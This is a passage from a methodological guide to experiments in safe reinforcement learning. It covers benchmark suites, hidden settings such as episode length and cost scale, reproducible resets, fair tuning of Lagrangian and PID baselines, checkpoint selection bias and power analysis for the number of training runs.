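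### Checking that a useful safe policy exists

A robot can always obey a speed limit by standing still, so the pilot has to show that some policy both does the task and stays within the budget. For the walking robot, researchers could train ordinary PPO on a modified reward that stops rising at 2.0 metres per second. If the trained policy walks steadily near that speed with almost no cost, a useful safe gait exists. A good constrained algorithm should then achieve at least roughly that policy's return on the original reward.

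At level 3 of CRAX's Lift task, the six-legged robot has to walk on its two central legs. The five algorithms that stayed within the budget had returns of at most 0.1, and the three that exceeded it had returns between 15.6 and 17.5. There may be no such gait, or the algorithms may be unable to find it. Until somebody produces one, the task provides little evidence about which algorithm handles the constraint better.

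Failed training runs do not prove that a task is impossible. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks on the engine of the video game Doom and designed them so that a player can always avoid the cost. They trained one constrained algorithm for 300 million steps on the hardest level of a task that involves collecting health items and avoiding poison, and it reached a return of 6.7. When they split the same number of steps evenly over the three levels, from easiest to hardest, the return rose to 18.8 and the mean cost rose from 3.9 to 4.9, so a much better policy existed than the one the first run found.

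### Varying the difficulty

Difficulty levels are most informative when they differ in only one respect. Each task in CRAX varies one main parameter across levels, such as the speed limit. The MetaDrive driving settings in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* change traffic density and map size together, so it is unclear which of the two made the paper's reward bonus harmful on the easiest setting and helpful on the hardest.

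A level labelled as harder may also not be harder in practice. On CRAX's Goal task, FOCOPS's return roughly doubled from level 1 to level 2, although level 2 is supposed to be harder. Running one reward-only and one constrained algorithm at each level would reveal such mismatches before the main study.

### What each suite can test

Safety Gym, released in 2019, became a model for later environments. In its tasks, robots reach goals, push boxes and press buttons among hazards. The software that links it to its physics engine received no updates after 2021, so Safety Gym is now useful mainly for reproducing older results. Safety-Gymnasium rebuilt Safety Gym's tasks and added speed limits, more robots and better camera images.

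Some suites are less realistic but give researchers more control over the experiment. *safe-control-gym* (2021) has only two kinds of system, a cart that balances a pole and a drone with four rotors, but researchers can read the equations of motion and apply the same disturbance repeatedly. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), which presents the same suite, argues that environments should be simple enough for wide adoption and should expose what engineers already know about the system. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that safe-control-gym may suit research on transfer to physical robots better than Safety Gym does, because it can imitate the imperfections of real hardware. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024), who present a rival suite in *GUARD*, criticise its very simple dynamics. Both judgments can be right, because a drone with known equations is good for testing how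 a controller reacts to a disturbance but cannot be used to study feet slipping on a floor.

Outside robotics, SafeOR-Gym has nine industrial planning problems. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides five tasks in running a power system, from bidding in an electricity market to supplying a data centre, with costs for harms such as overloaded lines and unsafe voltages. For algorithms that learn only from recorded data, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides DSRL, which contains more than 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, MetaDrive and Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has tasks for simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots.

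| Suite | Suited to claims about | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Reproducing older results | Outdated software |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Hazards, speed limits, several robots at once | Slow simulation |
| safe-control-gym | Methods that use known equations, response to disturbances | Two simple systems |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Running and navigation in short episodes | Starting states not reproducible |
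| HASARD | Avoiding harm using first-person images | Unrealistic physics |
| CRAX | Comparisons that need many runs and levels | Some types of collision missing |
| SafeOR-Gym | Planning with many simultaneous constraints | Software corrects many infeasible actions |
| PowerZooJax | Power systems | Tasks differ in many ways at once |
| DSRL | Learning from recorded data | Results depend on which episodes the data include |

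A suite may list a feature that doesn't work well enough to test anything. For example, CRAX offers camera images, but on five of its eight tasks no algorithm learned a meaningful policy from them, not even ordinary PPO. HASARD is the better choice for testing a claim about vision.

Scores from different suites are not interchangeable. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the four-legged Ant under the same speed limit in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium. Return levelled off near 3,000 in both, but after about 1.0 million training steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The navigation tasks in CRAX are deliberately harder than the Safety-Gymnasium originals, so comparing scores on them with published Safety-Gymnasium scores would be meaningless.

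### Settings that change results unnoticed

Two studies can use what looks like the same task and reach different conclusions because of a setting that neither paper discusses. Episode length is a common example. CRAX has a budget of 25 for episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, that budget allows 12.5% of steps to be unsafe in the shortest episodes but only 1.25% in the longest. A walking robot that exceeds the speed limit in 2% of steps would therefore count as safe over 1,000 steps, with a cost of 20, but unsafe over 2,000, with a cost of 40. Reporting budgets as the permitted share of unsafe steps, or as unsafe seconds per minute, makes them comparable.

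Liu and colleagues found that many methods exceeded the cost limit on Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks but stayed within it on the almost identical tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym. They attribute this to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps. That is plausible, but the two suites also use different physics engines, and Liu and colleagues did not vary episode length on its own.

Ending an episode when the robot falls also stops the cost count, so a robot that sprints and then collapses can stay within the budget. In CRAX, episodes end when a legged robot falls, except for the HalfCheetah, whose episodes always run to full length. Only the Pathway task adds a cost for the fall.

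Researchers should therefore report episode length, the share of episodes that end in a fall, and cost per step. They could also add a cost $c$ for each fall. If falls were the only source of cost, a budget $d$ would allow them in a share $d/c$ of episodes. Limiting falls to 1% of episodes with a budget of 25 would then require $c = 2{,}500$. A separate constraint on falls is cleaner because the robot cannot make up for more speeding by falling less.

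The opposite problem arises when an episode continues after an accident. In the MetaDrive experiments, neither a collision nor leaving the road ended the episode, so a car that got stuck could keep accumulating cost, and one accident might look like hundreds. HASARD offers variants in which any violation has immediate consequences. These variants suit claims about harms that must never happen.

How strict a budget is also depends on the scale of the cost. CRAX can record speeding either as 1 per step or in proportion to the excess speed, and neither scale is wrong. If a robot walks 0.1 metres per second too fast for 100 steps, its cost is 100 on the first scale and, with a weight of 1, 10 on the second. With a budget of 25, the first cost is four times the budget and the second is within it.

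In SafeOR-Gym, the cost depends partly on the actions the policy proposes. If a proposed production batch exceeds the available stock, for example, the software cuts the batch to a feasible size and records the difference as a cost. Ramanujam and colleagues can therefore detect bad decisions without having the simulated plant carry them out in full. But the plant may stay within its limits because of the correction rather than the policy, and a real plant would need the same correction.

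Suites usually set the budget to make the task interesting. The default budgets in HASARD were chosen by trial and error to pose a substantial challenge while leaving some margin for error. Staying within such a budget doesn't show that an algorithm would meet a real safety requirement. Averaging over several budgets, as Liu and colleagues do, can also hide a failure. An algorithm with costs of 1.8, 0.3 and 0.3 times the budget at strict, medium and loose settings averages 0.8, which counts as safe even though it exceeded the strict budget.

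### Checking that resets are reproducible

To compare two policies fairly, researchers often test them from the same starting states, which requires an environment that always produces the same starting state from a given seed. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* found that Bullet-Safety-Gym did not do this. The study therefore could not match episodes between algorithms and tested each policy on 200 unmatched episodes.

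MetaDrive had three less obvious problems:

- Test seeds 10,000 to 10,049 looked new, but the software took the remainder after division by 10,000, the number of training scenarios. The tests therefore used scenarios 0 to 49 from the training pool.
- Each reset drew new traffic whatever the scenario seed, so two policies on the same map could meet different cars.
- A simulator that ran several episodes in a row carried information over from one to the next, so results depended on the order of testing.

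The study held the traffic fixed and started a new simulator for each episode, after which five repeated episodes gave identical returns, costs and lengths. In an earlier evaluation on the medium setting, the catastrophe rate was 41% without the reward bonus and 26% with it. After these corrections, the rate was 26% without the bonus and 28% with it. The two evaluations also used different policies and numbers of episodes, so the corrections may not explain the whole change. The study could not obtain unseen scenarios, so its results apply only to the kind of roads used in training.

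The pilot check takes a few minutes. Researchers reset the environment twice with the same seed, replay the same list of actions each time, and compare every observation, reward and cost. They then run the episodes in reverse order and confirm that each episode's results stay the same. Finally, they print the internal scenario numbers for training and testing and look for overlap.

### Broad suites, small tests and the number of tasks

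A broad suite makes it harder to design a task around one's own method, and lets readers compare results with earlier work. But each task combines many difficulties, so the results rarely explain why an algorithm failed, which a small environment built to test one hypothesis can do. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), for example, changes the robots' dynamics over time in two familiar speed-limit tasks to test whether an algorithm stays safe as it adapts. Ideally, such a test compares two environments that differ only in the suspected cause of failure. If an algorithm is safe in one and unsafe in the other, that cause explains the difference, though perhaps only for that small environment. A study that claims to show that a method works and why it works needs both a broad suite and small environments.

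The more general a claim is, the more tasks it needs. One task, preferably at several levels, is enough for "this algorithm keeps this walking robot within its speed limit in this simulator". For a claim about legged robots in general, the tasks are a sample, and a simple calculation gives a minimum number. If two algorithms were equally good and each task were a coin toss, an algorithm chosen in advance would win all of four tasks 6% of the time and all of five tasks 3% of the time. With fewer than five tasks, even winning every one could easily be luck. Five is still an optimistic minimum, because tasks from one suite share robots, physics and cost functions and so are not independent.

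The tasks also need to be as varied as those the study makes claims about. At level 1 of CRAX's Push task, FOCOPS had a return of 64 within the budget, compared with 27 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the humanoid with a speed limit, both stayed within the budget, but FOCOPS had a return of 228 and PPO-Lagrangian 2,443. Testing only navigation tasks like Push would therefore have led to the opposite choice of algorithm from testing only walking tasks like the humanoid.

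CRAX has speed-limit tasks for five legged robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d), which is just enough to support a claim about speed limits on legged robots. A claim about safe reinforcement learning in general would need about five tasks from each of several families, such as navigation, locomotion and industrial planning. Researchers should report the results separately for each family, because an average over all the tasks would depend mainly on how many from each family they happened to include.

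## Choosing and tuning the baselines

A baseline is a method that researchers compare with their own by running both under the same conditions. Its settings can matter as much as the choice of method. On CRAX's Push task, FOCOPS earned more than twice the return of PPO-Lagrangian, but changing one of PPO-Lagrangian's settings put PPO-Lagrangian ahead. Researchers therefore have to justify how they tuned their baselines as well as which ones they included.

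### What each baseline shows

| Question | Baseline | Example for the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| What does safety cost? | An algorithm that ignores cost | Ordinary PPO |
| Does the constraint need special handling? | Cost subtracted from reward | PPO with a range of fixed penalties |
| Does the method beat the usual solution? | A Lagrangian method and its PID variant | PPO-Lagrangian, with and without PID |
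| Is learning necessary? | A classical controller or safety filter | A hand-designed gait at 2.0 metres per second |
| How good could a safe policy be? | An oracle, which has information or resources the other methods lack | PPO trained on a reward that stops rising just below the limit |
| Which part of the method works? | Ablations, which are versions with one part removed | The new method without its safety component |

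A study of transfer to hardware also needs baselines designed to withstand errors in the simulator. A trivial policy is a useful baseline too. Patterson and colleagues recall a reviewer who asked for a random player as a baseline for a program that played the card game hearts, because the scores meant little without one. For the walking robot, the equivalent is a policy that stands still.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) covers most of these types. Its method, PS2-RL, adds a safety layer to the policy. The layer uses a model of the robot to check that a backup policy could still return it to a safe region. If the check fails, the layer changes the proposed action as little as possible. In one task, a wheeled robot follows a path that swings outside its lane, and in the other, a drone flies a loop whose top is above a 3-metre ceiling. The table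 shows the share of test episodes without any violation and the typical distance from the path.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low fixed penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Learned policy with a conventional safety filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
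| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The agent trained with the high fixed penalty was much safer than SAC-Lagrangian on both tasks, and it also followed the path more closely on the drone task. A study with only the low penalty would have made subtracting cost from reward look ineffective. SAC-Lagrangian was at a disadvantage, though, because it limits average cost, while the test allowed no violations.

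The conventional filter was safe in every episode, so PS2-RL's advantage over it is in following the path. PS2-RL uses the robot's equations of motion, which SAC-Lagrangian does not, so part of the gap between their results comes from that information. Every baseline contains a learned policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a purely classical controller would have done as well.

Yun and colleagues calculated the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the wheeled robot safe, and used it as an oracle. When their learned backup policy had longer to recover, it covered 98.18% of that set on the cross-section they checked.

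Their ablation on the drone separates the effect of the safety layer from the effect of training with it. Removing the layer after training reduced the share of safe episodes to 0%. Adding it only after training kept every episode safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse. A policy trained with the layer does not have to learn to avoid violations by itself, so the 0% does not show that a policy trained without the layer would be unsafe. The high-penalty policy had no layer and was safe in 99.9% of episodes. To find out whether a component is necessary, researchers should also train and tune a version without it from the start.

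### How the Lagrangian baseline works

A Lagrangian algorithm turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by maximising

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected return and cost of policy $\pi$. The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training alternates between adjusting the multiplier and improving the policy. The numbers below come from a code example in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library, in which the multiplier starts at 0.001.

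1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and calculate the mean cost. Suppose it is 50.
2. Subtract the budget of 25, which leaves an excess of 25.
3. Update the multiplier with $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.035, it rises to $0.001 + 0.035 \times 25 = 0.876$. The maximum with 0 prevents a negative penalty, which would reward unsafe behaviour.
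4. Score each action with $(A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1 + \lambda)$. $A_r$ is how much more reward the action led to than the policy averages from the same state, and $A_c$ is the same for cost. At $\lambda = 0.876$, cost has 47% of the weight.
5. Make high-scoring actions more likely, using the normal PPO update, and return to step 1.

Programs implement step 3 differently, so a learning rate copied from one to another can produce a very different baseline. SafePO uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so its first step is about 0.035 whatever the excess. The multiplier then rises to only 0.036, and cost has 3.5% of the weight instead of 47%. CRAX lists a learning rate of 3 but measures the excess per time step, so an excess of 25 in a 1,000-step episode adds $3 \times 0.025 = 0.075$ to the multiplier under the formula above.

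The right multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward were ten times larger, the penalty would have to be ten times larger too. SafePO's developers found that rescaling rewards automatically did not always help, particularly for Hopper and Walker2d with speed limits, so a study of the walking robot should try training with and without it. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of another library, OmniSafe, warns that a high starting value or learning rate for the multiplier can lead to low reward, while a low one can lead to violations.

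Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why cost tends to swing above and below the budget. The multiplier accumulates past excess, so it keeps rising while cost is above the budget, even if cost is falling quickly. When cost falls to the budget of 25, the multiplier is at its peak, so it pushes cost below the budget. The multiplier then shrinks until cost exceeds the budget again.

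Their remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard technique in engineering:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\Delta_k\big).$$

Here $e_k$ is the current excess, $I_k$ is the accumulated excess and $\Delta_k$ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or 0 if cost fell. The first term reacts immediately and disappears when the excess does. The last term raises the penalty while cost is still rising towards the budget. This method has three settings to tune, $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$, instead of one learning rate.

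### Fixed, automatic and PID penalties compared

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how much the automatic penalty update contributes in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on four navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, using 25 fixed penalties per task and ten seeds per penalty. They then compared the fixed penalty whose cost met the budget with the ordinary Lagrangian update.

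The best fixed penalty differed from task to task, and larger penalties reduced return. The automatic update matched the best fixed penalty on two tasks and earned a higher return on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the order of learning, since the automatic penalty starts near zero and the policy learns the task before becoming safer. They did not test this explanation separately. Phasing in a fixed penalty gradually would be a good way to do so.

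Evidence for the PID variant is mixed. Stooke and colleagues found that it improved performance and made results less sensitive to settings. But *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that both versions oscillate, and they propose another controller.

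Spoor and colleagues measured how often cost exceeded the limit after first reaching it. PID reduced this from 44.7% of training steps to 17.3% on the Circle task and from 20.8% to 2.2% on Push. PID made little difference on Button (24.4% without it and 26.6% with it), and on Goal the PID variant never reached the limit.

However, they tried only one PID configuration, with $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$ and $K_D = 0$. With these values, a steady excess of 25 adds 0.0025 to the penalty at each update, so the penalty takes about 400 updates to reach 1. This controller may therefore have failed on Goal only because it was too slow. A study that includes the PID variant has to tune it for the task.

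### How tuning can reverse a ranking

Tomilin and colleagues ran their main CRAX experiments with settings that other researchers had tuned for walking-robot tasks without constraints. One of these settings was a PPO clip range of 0.3, which means the objective does not reward an update for changing an action's probability by more than 30%. Lowering the clip range to 0.1 on Push raised the return of PPO-Lagrangian from 25 to 81, of its PID variant from 31 to 81, and of P3O from 34 to 82. FOCOPS, which does not use a clip range, had previously led with a return of 50.

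The table shows how the ranking depends on the rule for choosing settings. It covers all the general settings that Tomilin and colleagues varied on Push, one at a time, with three seeds each. Mean cost is in brackets.

| Algorithm | Return with default settings | Highest return at any cost | Highest return with mean cost of at most 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 81.2 (24.9) | 81.2 (24.9) |
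| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 31.4 (25.2) | 81.4 (25.1) | 75.3 (24.9) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 82.1 (25.9) | 38.0 (25.0) |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 (24.2) | 53.5 (26.4) | 50.3 (24.2) |

With default settings, FOCOPS ranks first and PPO-Lagrangian last. If settings are chosen without regard to cost, FOCOPS ranks last. If they must stay strictly within the cost budget, PPO-Lagrangian ranks first and P3O last. Giving every algorithm the same default settings was unfair here because it favoured FOCOPS, the only one that didn't depend on a badly chosen value.

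The comparison is slightly unfair to FOCOPS, which had nine configurations in this test while the others had eleven. In a separate test with longer training, lowering a setting specific to FOCOPS raised its return on Push from 53 to 71. A gap of about ten points may remain, but three seeds are too few to be sure. For example, the PID variant with its default settings scored 31 in the first test and 21 in the second, although the second had more training.

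The unconstrained baseline used to measure how much return is lost to safety needs tuning too. On Push, ordinary PPO with default settings had a return of 64.5 and a cost of 228, while tuned PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return and stayed within the cost budget. Ordinary PPO would probably also have improved with a lower clip range, so this comparison is not good evidence that the safety constraint increases return.

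Tuning only the safety settings would have missed most of this. Changing PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier learning rate from 3 to 10 or 30 left its return on Push between 24 and 39. Cost stayed close to 25 in almost every configuration, so a researcher who checked only that the baseline met its budget would have seen nothing wrong.

### Designer bias

Patterson and colleagues use the term *designer's curse* for the advantage researchers unintentionally give their own algorithm. Researchers have spent months adjusting it and finding the tasks where it does well, but they know the baselines much less closely. In one example, a "new" algorithm called DeepQ easily beats DQN, a well-known method, on a simulated moon landing. But DQN's settings came from a different task. After retuning, DQN performs much better and DeepQ's apparent advantage disappears.

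Researchers who claim that a new method fixes a weakness of an old one need to tune the old method more thoroughly than the new one. One working configuration is enough to show that the new method succeeds, but they can't conclude that the old method fails until they have ruled out other settings. If PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the walking robot's budget at one learning rate, for example, the problem may lie with the learning rate as much as with the algorithm.

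Patterson and colleagues suggest testing a baseline on tasks where its designers reported good results, with the settings they used, so that the designers' bias favours the baseline. Another option is to handicap the new method, for example by giving it a smaller neural network. If the new method still wins, the result is more convincing, although the size of its advantage remains unknown.

### A fair tuning procedure

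Trying more configurations makes an algorithm look better even if none of them is an improvement. Suppose every configuration has the same true return, and chance errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of five configurations will appear about 6 points better than it is, and the best of 20 about 9. This is *maximisation bias*, and equal tuning together with a fresh test is the usual protection against it. For the walking robot, the procedure could be:

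1. List 20 configurations for each algorithm before training starts, including general settings such as the clip range. An algorithm with more settings gets fewer values of each, not more configurations.
2. Train each configuration from the same three seeds, for the same number of time steps.
3. Among configurations with a mean cost of at most 25 in every run, choose the one with the highest mean return on the original reward. If none qualifies, choose the one with the lowest mean cost.
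4. If the best value of a setting is at the end of its range, extend the range and give the other algorithms equally many extra configurations.
5. Train the chosen configuration from ten new seeds and report only those runs.

This takes 70 runs per algorithm before any extensions, or about 29 hours at the 25 minutes CRAX needs to simulate a run of its humanoid. A statistical test can then assess whether the remaining differences between algorithms could be due to chance.

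The rule in step 3 has a weakness. Lagrangian algorithms aim for exactly 25, and whether they land above or below it is a matter of chance. This is why P3O drops from 82 to 38 in the table above, as most of its configurations exceeded the budget by less than 1. Researchers can avoid this by tuning the training budget along with the other settings, and they should do so for every algorithm. A robot trained with a budget of 22 and tested against 25 has some room for error.

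Training budgets should be set in time steps, not episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, a robot that falls after 100 steps gets 100,000 steps of practice, while one that stays upright for all 1,000 steps gets a million. Pretraining steps count towards the budget, including any used to train a backup policy. Algorithms can also take different amounts of computing time for the same number of steps. On CRAX's reaching task, SAC took about three times as long as PPO because it stores its experience and reuses each step 16 times on average. Reporting computing time alongside steps lets readers judge both.

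Patterson and colleagues recommend new seeds for the final test but note that researchers can still choose the wrong configuration this way. Running the chosen configuration many times then gives a precise estimate of its performance, which may be lower than the best the algorithm could do. Their alternative is to train every configuration about ten times, draw many random samples from those runs with replacement, and pick the best configuration in each sample. The spread of the winners' scores includes the uncertainty about which configuration is best.

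Tuning separately for every task shows performance under ideal conditions, which an engineer may be unable to reproduce. Tuning on a few tasks and keeping the settings for the rest is closer to real use. For instance, a study could tune on Hopper and Ant and then test the same settings on Walker2d.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Training programs periodically save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*. Reporting the best one creates the same bias as reporting the best configuration. Suppose a run saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true mean cost of 30, and the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 16. If each checkpoint is tested on ten episodes, its estimated cost has a standard error of about 5. Each checkpoint then has roughly a 16% chance of appearing to meet the budget of 25, and there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 will appear to meet it.

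Spoor and colleagues argue that selecting a checkpoint suits Lagrangian methods, which approach the limit gradually and are not designed to respect it throughout training. This is reasonable if an engineer will install one saved policy, but it favours algorithms whose policies vary widely during training, because they produce more good policies to choose from as well as more bad ones. On the Circle task, the best returns among policies that met the limit differed by less than 2% between the ordinary and PID versions, although the ordinary version spent far more of its training above the limit. A study should therefore apply the same selection rule to every algorithm and also report the final policies.

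Testing the selected checkpoint on new episodes removes the bias from its reported cost. A study can select a checkpoint in each run on ten episodes and then test it on 1,000 new ones, the number Yun and colleagues used for each of their ten seeds. In the example above, the standard error falls to about 0.5, so the test would show a mean cost near 30. If the checkpoint fails, that failure is the result for the run, because trying another checkpoint would turn the test episodes into selection episodes.

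When violations are uncommon, selecting on 100 episodes rather than ten is worth the extra simulation. A policy that breaks the limit in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of showing no violation in ten episodes, but only a 0.6% chance in 100. Evaluating the selected policy on fresh episodes does not improve the selection.

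## How many training runs and test episodes to use

The tuning procedure for the walking robot ended with ten new training runs per algorithm, and each selected policy was then tested in 1,000 new episodes. Many studies use far fewer runs. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the reinforcement learning papers from a large 2022 machine learning conference. Of the 18 papers that used a standard set of simulated robots, 11 had three to five training runs per algorithm, and only three had more than ten. Whether three to five runs are enough depends on how much the results vary and how small a difference the study has to detect.

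### Variation between runs and within runs

Suppose researchers train an algorithm $n$ times and test each of the $n$ policies in $m$ episodes. The cost of episode $j$ in run $i$ is

$$C_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the algorithm's true mean cost, $a_i$ is the amount by which the policy from run $i$ differs from that mean, and $e_{ij}$ is the amount by which the episode differs from the policy's own mean. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of $a_i$ (between runs) and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of $e_{ij}$ (within a run). Averaging over the $m$ episodes of a run reduces the variance of the episode term to $\sigma_w^2/m$. It does nothing to $a_i$, which every episode of that run shares. Averaging over $n$ independent runs then divides both terms by $n$:

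$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{C}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true mean. The table shows the standard error for the walking robot if $\sigma_b = 8$ and $\sigma_w = 20$.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Test episodes in total | Standard error of mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.0 |
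| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.9 |

With ten runs, testing each policy on ten times as many episodes barely reduces the standard error. Doubling the runs and halving the episodes per run cuts the standard error by about a quarter, but doubles the amount of training.

If training one run takes compute $c_r$ and simulating one test episode takes $c_e$, the most precise estimate for a given total compute comes from $m = (\sigma_w/\sigma_b)\sqrt{c_r/c_e}$ episodes per run. A CRAX run takes 500 million steps and an episode takes 1,000, so the formula gives about 1,800 episodes, which add less than 0.4% to the run's compute. If training took only a million steps, the best number would be about 80. Long test sessions therefore make sense when training is long, but only because they add so little to the total compute.

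*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) trained two kinds of neural network, one with memory and one without, from the same 30 seeds on a small task in which an agent searches a grid for a ball. Every finished policy was then tested three more times on the same 64 maps. Randomness in the test episodes accounted for 16% of the variance between runs for the network with memory and 37% for the one without. The rest came from real differences between the policies. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points in success rate would require 43 runs of each network with one test session per run, and still 36 with three sessions.

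Extra test episodes matter more when each run is judged pass or fail. Reveron-Fonseca counted the task as learned if a policy's success rate was above a threshold at two consecutive tests during training. Repeating the tests with new random actions changed this verdict for eight of the 30 runs with memory. With more testing, detecting a 10-point difference took 46 runs instead of 93. More testing also makes verdicts more reliable under the rule that every run of the walking robot must have a mean cost of at most 25. With $\sigma_w = 20$, a policy whose true mean cost is 22 would fail that rule 32% of the time in a test of ten episodes, 7% of the time in 100 episodes and almost never in 1,000.

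The choice of test maps can also limit precision. If every policy is tested on the same 64 maps and those maps are unusually easy, all the policies look better than they are, and extra runs do not correct this. To estimate the gap between the two networks on new maps to within 5 points, Reveron-Fonseca would have needed 178 runs instead of 21. No number of runs would have been enough to estimate the performance of the network without memory by itself that precisely. A study of navigation among hazards can avoid the problem by drawing a new layout for every test episode, so that differences between layouts become part of $\sigma_w$ and average out.

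### Power analysis

Power is the probability that a study detects a difference that exists. A power analysis finds the number of runs needed for acceptable power, usually 80%, while limiting the probability of a false positive, usually to 5%. A false positive is a finding that two equally good algorithms differ. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) is a tutorial on power analysis for reinforcement learning.

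Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the run means and $\delta$ the smallest difference worth detecting. With $n$ runs of each algorithm, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so that is the threshold for declaring a real one. For 80% of studies to clear the threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Solving for $n$ gives

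$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For $\sigma = 8$ and a cost difference of 10, this is about 10 runs per algorithm. The formula assumes that $\sigma$ is known and that the averages follow a bell curve. A t-test, which estimates $\sigma$ from the same runs, needs 11 or 12. Comparing one algorithm with a fixed budget takes fewer runs, because the budget has no sampling error. Showing that a mean cost of 15 is below a budget of 25 would take about eight runs with the t-test.

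Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of runs needed, so detecting a cost difference of 5 takes about 40 runs per algorithm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers further training of existing models with reinforcement learning, gives similar figures. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

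As an example, Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, on the HalfCheetah robot. A pilot study with five runs per variant gave mean returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. If the true difference was as large as the observed one, a study with five runs per variant had a 51% chance of missing it, and a study with ten had a 19% chance. They then trained each variant ten times and found a clear difference.

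A pilot of five runs gives a poor estimate of $\sigma$, more often too low than too high. Colas and colleagues show that an estimate 40% too low, which is not unusual with five runs, can lead researchers to plan seven runs when they need 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more runs in the main study than the formula gives.

Twenty pilot runs may be more than the main study requires. Researchers can instead use fewer and plan with a deliberately high value of $\sigma$. If five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 8, the upper limit for $\sigma$ with 80% confidence is 12.5, and the study needs about 25 runs per algorithm. If 20 pilot runs have the same standard deviation, the upper limit is 9.4, and the study needs 14. Tuning runs can also help estimate $\sigma$. Twenty configurations with three runs each provide a lot of information about the variation between runs, provided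 that researchers compare runs only within a configuration and leave out configurations that failed to learn.

The pilot is an even worse guide to $\delta$. Colas and colleagues also compared two sets of five runs of the same program, and a t-test found a significant difference ($p = 0.031$). A researcher who used that difference as $\delta$ would have planned a study to detect an effect that did not exist. A better $\delta$ comes from the application, for example the smallest change in speeding that would affect which policy an engineer installs.

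### The CRAX experiment with 20 runs

Few studies have enough runs to show how much less precise a smaller study would have been. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of eight algorithms 20 times on the easiest level of each of the eight CRAX tasks. They calculated the 95% confidence interval for the final score from the first two runs, the first three and so on, and expressed half its width as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over algorithms, tasks, return and cost, this half-width fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. Further runs narrowed it only slowly. The paper's main experiments used ten runs.

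This pattern does not show that five runs are enough. The usual interval is so wide at two runs mainly because two results give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. Its half-width is 9.0 standard deviations at two runs, 2.5 at three, 1.2 at five, 0.7 at ten and 0.5 at 20, so the curve would bend at about five runs on almost any task. A half-width of 22% is also large for a safety claim. Around a mean cost of 22, it gives an interval from 17 to 27, which includes the budget of 25.

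The half-width also varied widely between tasks. With ten runs, it was about 5% for reaching targets and for circling, but about 30% for pushing a block, walking with raised feet and walking past hazard zones. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 runs because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy.

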